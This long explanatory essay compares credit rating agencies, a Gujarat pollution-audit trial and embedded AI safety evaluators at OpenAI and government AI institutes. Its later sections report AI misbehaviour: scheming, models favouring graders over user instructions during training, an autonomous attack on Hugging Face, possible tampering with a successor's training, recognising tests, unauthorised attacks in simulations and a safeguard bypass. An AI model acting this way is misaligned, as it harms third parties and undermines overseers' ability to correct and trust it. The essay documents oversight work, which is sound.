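In 1936 US regulators prohibited banks from buying "speculative" bonds, as defined by the ratings in "recognized rating manuals". In modern terms, banks could buy only bonds rated BBB− or better, known as investment grade. State insurance regulators later used ratings to decide how much capital an insurer had to hold against its bonds.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, did something similar for brokers in 1975. It worried that a bogus firm might sell AAA ratings to anyone who paid, so it accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Over the next 25 years it recognised just four more and never published its criteria. Mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

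These rules gave ratings a value that did not depend on their accuracy. A bank could use a high rating to satisfy the regulator even if it distrusted the rating, and it couldn't buy a low-rated bond that it thought was safe. White points out that some regulated investors may have preferred inflated ratings. A risky bond pays more interest, so a manager who bought one with a good rating could earn more and still appear to be within the safety limits. Meanwhile S&P, rather like the Royal Society, printed a disclaimer telling readers not to rely on its ratings "in making any investment decision".

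The agencies also changed whom they charged. Moody's began charging bond issuers, the companies and governments that borrow, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. White lists several possible reasons but thinks nobody has established the right one. One is that investors could now photocopy a friend's manual instead of buying one. Another is that the Penn Central railway's bankruptcy in 1970 may have made nervous issuers willing to pay for reassurance, although investors should then have been willing to pay more too. The agencies may also have realised that issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to banks and insurers. That would explain why issuers agreed to pay, but not the timing, because the rule for banks was already more than thirty years old.

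### Shopping for a rating

An agency that charges issuers has a reason to keep them happy, because a disappointed issuer can hire another agency. White also describes a model by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp in which ratings are too high even though every agency is honest. This inflation requires only that agencies make mistakes and that issuers can choose which rating to buy.

Suppose each of two agencies is equally likely to grade a bond one step too high or one step too low, and that their errors are independent. The issuer sees both grades and uses the better one. That grade will be too low only if both agencies were too harsh, which happens a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters it will be too high, so the average error is

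*¾ × (+1) + ¼ × (−1) = +½ step*

If the issuer can try a third agency, the average error rises to three-quarters of a step. This bias comes from the issuer's freedom to choose, so replacing a corrupt agency with an honest one would not remove it.

For about three decades, however, the main complaint was that the agencies were too tough. In 1995 a Colorado school district sued Moody's, claiming that it had deliberately underrated the district's bonds because the district had not asked it for a rating. The courts dismissed the case. White thinks the agencies' concern for their reputations kept the conflict of interest in check during this period, for two reasons. There were thousands of issuers, so no single one could hurt an agency much by leaving. The issuers' finances were also fairly easy to understand, so others would quickly have noticed an obviously wrong rating.

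### How bad mortgages received top ratings

Neither condition held for the mortgage securities that banks sold in the 2000s. To make one, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors the rights to the repayments, divided into slices. The senior slices lost money only after the junior ones had been wiped out. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning that the borrowers had weak credit records, but between 80 and 95 per cent of a typical subprime security got the top rating.

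A pool of just two loans shows how this could seem reasonable. Suppose each loan has a 10 per cent chance of default. The junior slice loses money if either loan defaults, and the senior slice only if both do. If the loans default independently, the chances of a loss are

*junior: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent*

*senior: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent*

The lower-rated slices were hard to sell, so banks then pooled slices from many securities and divided the new pool in the same way, creating collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, CDOs transformed the mortgage market by creating a new source of demand for these slices. In the example, a senior claim on two junior slices from separate pools loses money only if both slices do. The chance of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 per cent, which makes the new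 claim look safer than any of the original loans.

All these figures depend on the loans defaulting independently. If they all default together or not at all, every slice has the same 10 per cent chance of a loss, and the senior slice is ten times as risky as it seemed. The agencies knew that defaults were somewhat connected, but they badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. While prices were rising, a family that fell behind on its payments could sell the house or take out a new loan. Prices stopped rising in mid-2006 and then fell, so families in many places lost both options at the same time.

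The rating agencies had almost no experience with these mortgage securities, and they advised the banks on how to design them. A few investment banks supplied most of this high-margin business, so an agency could lose a large part of its income if one unhappy bank left. Banks also benefited from high ratings because they needed capital worth only 1.6 per cent of the value of a mortgage security rated AA or better, compared with 4 per cent for ordinary mortgages or lower-rated securities.

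White reports International Monetary Fund figures on securities issued between 2005 and 2007 that S&P originally rated AAA. By the end of June 2009, S&P had downgraded 63 per cent of the simpler mortgage securities, 52 per cent to below investment grade. It had downgraded 90 per cent of the slices of CDOs, 80 per cent to below investment grade.

Some of this was honest error. Weill (2010), who had led the team monitoring mortgage securities at Moody's, told the commission that in early 2007 the agency believed the mortgage securities it rated had "sufficient credit protection". But Insurance Journal (2011) reports that a Senate inquiry released documents showing that both Moody's and S&P had failed to heed internal warnings. An agency with a new, untested model has to make many judgement calls, and a large customer's wishes can influence them without anyone deciding to lie.

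### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

It is hard to tell from the mortgage failures how much harm the source of payment did, because the agencies were also using untested models in a housing boom. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found a cleaner comparison in the 1970s. Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds. The economists compared the ratings that the two agencies gave the same corporate bonds, using bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, before and after S&P started charging issuers.

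In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower at first, but rose to match Moody's after S&P started charging issuers. A change in the economy could not easily explain this, because it should have affected Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, which were those that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The researchers used lower credit quality to identify the second group.

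The average increase was about 20 per cent of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. That effect is small compared with the fall in mortgage securities' ratings, where more than half of S&P's AAA ratings dropped by at least four letter grades. The switch to charging issuers therefore cannot explain the later failure by itself, unless its effect became much stronger when agencies depended on a few large customers.

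The study covers one switch by one agency, so anything else that changed at S&P in 1974 could have contributed to the higher ratings. The higher ratings may also have been no less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, and it reinterprets the higher ratings as better informed. An issuer that pays for a rating may well share more information. This could also explain why only some ratings rose, because private information probably matters most for weaker companies. It is less clear why better information would so consistently have favored the issuers who paid.

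### Does reputation keep agencies honest?

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes the agencies' main defence, which is that they would be foolish to sell good ratings because no single fee is worth risking the investor confidence on which their business so heavily depends. Moody's adds that for eighty years, lower-rated bonds have consistently defaulted more often than higher-rated ones.

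That record shows that the ratings contained information, but the information may not have come from the agencies. White notes that an agency could get the same result by copying the market, where riskier bonds already pay more interest. Moody's first ratings are better evidence for the defence, because investors reacted to them when no regulation gave investors a reason to. The decades of complaints about harsh ratings also support the defence.

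But an agency can lose business by being strict, usually sooner than it would suffer any damage from being lenient. White reports that Moody's lost market share in 2007 after it tightened its standards for securities based on commercial mortgages. In 2009, when banks repackaged some of the downgraded mortgage securities, they avoided Moody's because its method was stricter. Reputation can restrain an agency only if the people choosing it want accurate ratings, and these customers wanted high ones.

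Regulation weakened the restraint further. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that reputation can keep ratings sound whoever pays, and that regulators' reliance on ratings probably did more to distort them. White's history supports part of this, because an agency with a guaranteed market has less to fear from a bad reputation. The agencies were also slow to downgrade borrowers as far back as the 1930s, long before issuers paid. But neither the rule for banks nor the rule for brokers easily explains why S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's, as Jiang and colleagues found. The bank rule was in force long before S&P changed whom it charged, and the broker rule, which came the year after that change, applied to Moody's ratings as well.

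Going back to charging investors would still leave some conflicts of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond would like its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises a study that found preliminary evidence of ratings biased towards paying clients' positions. The bias was smaller where the rated company's investors were more sophisticated.

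### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had the same problem with its pollution audits. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting factories to have an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board.

The court had added safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off any who filed false reports. Yet the board, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking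 all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of a new system, which the researchers ran with the board in 2009 and 2010 at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half the factories at random to the new system and left the rest under the old one, so that the two groups would be alike in other respects.

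Under the new system, a factory had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

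Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system. The legal limit for fine dust from boiler chimneys, one of the pollutants they measured, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of factories just under the limit, between three-quarters of it and the limit itself, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of factories over the limit, and the colleges found 59 per cent. The auditors had probably chosen figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

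Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Under the new system, auditors still put 39 per cent of dust readings just below the limit, whereas 14 per cent of the repeat measurements fell in that range.

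About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new system were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from one factory to another.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

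The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. Only they had much to fear from an honest report, since the board rarely closed a factory or had its power cut off for going slightly over a limit. It took or threatened such action in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. More truthful audits reduced pollution because the board was prepared to act on them.

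### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so they could not measure the effect of each, which would have required many more factories. Some of these measures would probably also have failed alone. Factories could still have shopped for a lenient auditor if assignment had not been random, and auditors could have taken higher pay without improving their work if nobody had checked it.

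The bonuses started a year later. Reported pollution had been falling at the factories under the new system, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, which suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution and then did so less. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because something else could have changed at the same time. There is also slight evidence that the checks mattered by themselves. Auditors who had just had a reading unexpectedly checked at a factory under the old system then reported more accurately at other such factories.

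The reform is harder to apply to credit ratings than to pollution audits. An engineer can repeat a pollution measurement ten days later and see whether the auditor lied. A rating is a forecast, and even a bond that deserves its AAA rating can occasionally default, so it may take years and many bonds to show that an agency is too generous. Random assignment would stop issuers from shopping for favorable ratings, but regulators would find it much harder to reward accuracy. The audit trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

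Gujarat kept much of the new system. 3ie (2019), which supported the trial, reports that the board approved random assignment, preset fees and repeat checks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed amount. The trial did not test this arrangement, in which factories pay for their own audits again but can no longer choose the auditor or the fee.

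India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that independence will also require pooled payment and strong penalties for false reports.

### The four questions

Bond issuers chose their rating agencies, but only from those that regulators recognised. In Gujarat, factories chose their auditors until the researchers, and later a computer program, chose for them.

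Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, and issuers have mostly paid since. Unlike the Hartford boiler insurer, a rating agency had no contractual duty to compensate anyone when something it had approved failed. In Gujarat, factories paid their auditors directly under the old system. During the trial, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and in the second year they earned more if they were accurate.

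Investors could check an ordinary company's rating against its published accounts, but few could analyse a mortgage security containing thousands of loans. Some of the people best able to check worked for the agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's finding that one agency's monitoring staff judged CDOs more accurately than the team that rated them for customers. In Gujarat, anyone with the right equipment and permission to enter could have repeated the measurements, but hardly anyone did before the trial.

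The agencies were slow to correct their mistakes. They still rated Lehman Brothers' short-term debt as investment grade on the morning the bank declared bankruptcy in September 2008. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated mortgage ratings, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes. The SEC barred agencies from rating complex securities they had helped to design and made them publish more about their methods and past performance. But the 2010 financial reform law left issuers paying for ratings, and the Progressive Policy Institute points out that in 2020 the Federal Reserve was still using the recognised agencies' ratings to decide which corporate bonds it could buy. In Gujarat, an auditor who filed a false report under the old system could in theory lose his certificate, but the board gave most reports only a cursory review. In the second year of the trial, an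 auditor whose reports were inaccurate could lose up to a third of the top fee.

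## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Under Gujarat's old rules, a factory chose its own auditor, but a second laboratory could still have measured emissions from the same chimney. Outsiders often cannot make a similar check of an AI developer's safety claims, because the training records and unreleased models are on the company's computers. For this reason, several AI evaluators asked in 2026 to work inside the companies. These embedded evaluators can see much more than other evaluators, but only with the company's permission.

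### Four evaluators

In November 2026 OpenAI picked four organisations for its first embedded assessments: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. It also examines whether developers' arguments about risk are sound. Donors pay for most of its work, and in 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, raised about $17 million for it. In its early years METR took no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though they gave it computing credits and free access to models.

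Apollo Research, founded in 2023, studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Its early funding included grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and it now also offers a monitoring product. In December 2025, Apollo reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had about the same ability and inclination to scheme as other recent models, and was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Two months later, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

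Transluce, another non-profit, investigates behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and builds tools for other researchers to study AI agents. Goodfire, a company with private investors, specialises in interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its answers.

### Why test before the model is finished

Outside testing was already common. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described it as a way to confirm the company's safety claims, or add evidence for them, and to guard against blind spots. But evaluators usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. Some had less than a week, some had more than twenty working days, and others got access only when the public did.

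Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model only once it is finished is too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by questioning a model. Finally, a finished model may recognise that it is being tested.

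Apollo's main example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test, so Apollo argued that no test of a finished model could have caught it.

Some of Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI supports the argument. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations found that models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders as this training went on. An evaluator who saw only the final version of a model might have noticed this tendency but could not have seen it increase during training.

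Embedding evaluators also has drawbacks. A company that opens its training records risks exposing designs that competitors could copy or attackers could exploit, and its staff have to spend time explaining the records. Apollo Research has proposed that an outsider could inspect the sensitive material and publish only a conclusion. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills, which one evaluator could build by working with several companies.

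Publishing only the evaluator's conclusion would protect trade secrets, but readers would have to take it on trust. Boyle's readers could at least look for faults in his long account of an experiment. Readers who get only a verdict have to ask who gave it and under what conditions.

### From METR's report to a promise

On 19 May 2026, METR published a report on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Apollo later cited it for the point that many risks depend as much on the controls and norms around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator who accepts this has to study the company as well as its models.

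After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. Public worry about AI grew as details emerged. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay backing embedded evaluators, and his company pledged to give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedding evaluators.

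None of these promises settled what an evaluator could read or publish. Six days later, more than a hundred people proposed five conditions in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and people who worked for evaluators.

Under the first, no AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make the evaluator's pay depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control over its report. A fixed fee would satisfy the signatories, but an evaluator who receives one may still want to be invited back.

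The second condition is that a company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. The third is that evaluators should be able to describe their methods, findings and access, speak directly to the company's board, and publish their evidence. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.

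The fourth condition would protect evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unflattering conclusions. The fifth defines employee-like access more precisely than Altman had. It would give evaluators access to the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable work, and let them talk to relevant staff one to one. The signatories made an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

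The Forum had already written a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work. According to the letter, METR's May report was one of its early uses. Unlike the boiler code, which set the pressure a boiler could carry, AEF-1 sets no line between a safe model and a dangerous one. But it gives evaluators a common way to report what a company let them do, so readers can compare arrangements. The signatories wrote that far more work was needed.

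Some signatories stood to gain from the letter. The chief executive and chief scientist of Transluce signed it in a personal capacity, as did a member of METR's policy staff, and both organisations were working inside OpenAI's programme before the end of the year. This is a reason to scrutinise their claim that every company needs embedded evaluators, but less of a reason to doubt the conditions, since most of them would make it harder for an evaluator to do poor work.

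OpenAI published its own terms on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the terms named four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers often accept such a delay because attackers could use an unrepaired flaw. The delay becomes a problem if the company can keep extending it, which is why the Forum's time limit matters.

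### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

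Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had read an executive's email. She had received access to the account for recruiting, and she said she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a joint account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. They denied leaking a story to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its internal policies during the work. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR or to give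 auditors much less access.

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

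OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. But the two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time, and that matters to any embedded evaluator. If employees do not know what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious ones will say very little, even if the company never meant to silence anyone.

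Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how its staff could work with outside organisations. In November, OpenAI did so for the pilot and set strict rules. It also kept working with METR, so what Korbak and colleagues feared most did not happen.

### What OpenAI's pilot allowed

The company announced the pilot on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations got different tasks. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run. Apollo would investigate four claims:

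- that training had not rewarded models for subverting their developers' controls
- that strong tests did not bring out such behaviour
- that models had not attempted it during internal use
- that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it

Goodfire would analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce would study how well OpenAI's internal tests detected deception and similar behaviour.

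Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The table below compares these terms, and some of Apollo's, with the Forum's conditions.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No set length | Six weeks for Transluce; four months for a team of six from Apollo |
| Pay | Nothing that depends on the findings | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks |
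| Staff | No rule on who approves individuals | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Access | The same as senior employees doing comparable work | A handful of models and selected tests and records for Transluce; OpenAI rules on requests for more |
| Interviews | Direct, one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who is not on an approved list |
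| Redaction | For a limited time, to protect a short list of interests | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
| Internal-only models | Findings published, subject to the same redactions | Transluce can test at least one but cannot publish the results |
| Appeals | Unfiltered contact with the board | OpenAI's executives, then the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly |

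Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, and critics agreed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, which staff use to message one another. She thought interviews mattered because employees "tell you what you're missing".

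Apollo's terms also limit how it can use interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Such a rule is defensible because one engineer may be mistaken, but OpenAI can also refuse to confirm something true. Apollo may then say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

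The redaction rule in Transluce's agreement is broad, because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. But Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest of the report, can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Apollo's agreement limits redactions a little more tightly, since OpenAI cannot ask for one simply because a finding is unfavourable.

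The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to reconcile with the case for embedding. Apollo had argued that some of the worst risks arise while only the company is using a model, but Transluce will not be able to tell the public what it finds about such models. OpenAI may reasonably want to keep unreleased products secret from its competitors. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, but it is part of the organisation being examined. The ban may not cover all four evaluators, since Apollo plans to publish a report that deals partly with internal use.

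OpenAI defended the pilot. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". A spokesperson told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators could ask to speak to people who were not on the list, and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships. The Forum had offered a standard two months earlier, although none had general agreement. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He still welcomed the pilot, because nobody had forced the company to let these evaluators in. Transluce described the six weeks as a first step, to be followed by a broader assessment in early 2027.

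Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole of Apollo's assignment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while talks continued.

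OpenAI had said Apollo's work would have two stages, so Chen may have meant that more access would come later. But if Meinke was right about the scope, Apollo could examine only part of the first of its four claims, and would learn little about internal use or whether anyone could detect a scheming model. Nightingale's researchers reached a similar view and, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. The evaluators and OpenAI had announced the pilot before they agreed on what it covered.

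### METR's report on Anthropic

An evaluator's independence is easier to judge from its reports than from its contracts. On 5 November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR writes that the report significantly raised fears that leading companies were close to building more powerful models without much human help. Some people called for new regulation as a result.

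This is only modest evidence of independence. Calls for regulation may have been unwelcome to Anthropic, but a finding that its AI greatly speeds up research could also impress customers and investors. An evaluator would show its independence more clearly by reporting that a company's case for the safety of its models was inadequate. METR's report was still useful, because outsiders cannot easily see how much of a company's research its own AI does, and they previously had to rely mostly on what the company told them.

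### Jobs, donors and future access

Evaluators' ties to the industry could bias their work. Staff may have worked at AI companies recently or hope to do so soon, competitors may own stakes in an evaluator, donors may have interests of their own, and an evaluator may need a company's goodwill to be given access again. Together, these pressures could lead to capture even if everyone involved is honest.

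People move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, which later chose Apollo to examine it. Few people understand how advanced models are trained, and many of them learned about it at the companies, so a strict ban on such moves would leave evaluators with less expertise, much as a boiler committee without company engineers would have known less about cutoffs. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which normally require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it examines. A waiting period does more to address ties to a past employer than an evaluator's hope of getting a job at the company in two years.

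Goodfire shows how the financial interests of evaluators and developers can become entangled. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and so part-owned a company that went on to examine the models of its main rival, OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks Goodfire's part in the pilot looks a lot like contract work. Its findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but people outside the company should give them less weight as an independent verdict than METR's or Transluce's.

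Donors can create a subtler conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. An evaluator that relied on his money could in principle have a reason to go easy on Anthropic or be hard on its competitors. Donors who worry about AI may also prefer alarming results, which would push an evaluator toward harsher findings. None of this shows that a donor has changed a finding. Many donors and long grants that do not depend on any single report would reduce the danger.

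The need for future access is the most serious of these problems because it affects every evaluator, however it is funded. Transluce takes no fee, but it hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027, and OpenAI will decide what Transluce sees. Without falsifying anything, an evaluator in that position could choose slightly easier questions or describe a bad result in slightly softer words, and nobody outside would notice. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest when factories could no longer choose them, but in the pilot the company still chooses its evaluators.

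The evaluators respond by being open about their limits. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, and publishes a policy on its independence. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can explain the limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights and regards as an essential part of the pilot. Meinke's complaint is the best evidence so far that an evaluator will use such rights, since Apollo had a lot to lose by annoying its host. However, a public complaint does not give Apollo access to the records. Readers who learn that Apollo saw too little know not to rely on a reassuring report, but they still do not know whether the models are safe.

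### The four questions

OpenAI chose the four organisations and approved the individuals whom Transluce sent. No public body could add an evaluator the company disliked. Embedding four organisations gave some protection against leniency, because if one was too lenient, another might contradict it. But their tasks only partly overlapped, which limited this protection.

Donors and investors supported the evaluators, and the company paid for the computing. Transluce's staff took no money from OpenAI for the pilot.

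Outsiders can run some of their own tests on a released model, but to repeat an assessment of a training run or an unreleased model, they would need the same access as the evaluator, which only OpenAI can grant. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will be able to compare Transluce's public report with the full one.

OpenAI can read Transluce's report before publication and point out mistakes, and Transluce can take disputes over redactions to the committee. Neither arrangement helps a member of the public who relies on an inaccurate report. By early December 2026, the pilot had produced a public quarrel about access but no published findings, so it was not yet known how OpenAI would respond to unwelcome ones.

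## Government AI institutes and the first audit requirements

OpenAI decides which evaluators may work inside the company and what they can see. A government could pass a law to override such a decision, but Britain and the United States set up their AI institutes without the power to overrule a company. Both institutes therefore depend largely on agreements with the companies whose models they test.

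### Two institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British one is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The American one belongs to NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards. Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. By May 2024, the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

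Britain and the United States both renamed their AI institutes in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still test models for risks to national security, but it now also had to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. This is a conflict of interest, because defending these companies gives CAISI a reason to play down faults in their models.

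The institutes get early access to models by agreement. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude before release. AISI has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, in May 2026, announced a partnership with Microsoft. Companies trust AISI enough to let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 2024 AISI argued that a state body can also draw on national security expertise that other evaluators lack.

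AISI publishes test results for named models, along with research papers and free software for evaluators. Some of its findings are unwelcome to the companies it relies on. In February 2026 it described an automated way to bypass the safeguards of the best-defended models, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A joint assessment with CAISI in July found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at cyberattacks. That finding may well be right, but it is weaker evidence of independence than the other two because it suited the US government.

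Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has also dropped "safety" from its name. In July 2026 AISI reported on a meeting in Seoul where members continued to work out best practice for evaluators and listed open questions. A year earlier, members had jointly tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Shared methods would let one institute repeat another's test, which matters because few other organisations can examine a model before its release.

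### A voluntary review with secret rules

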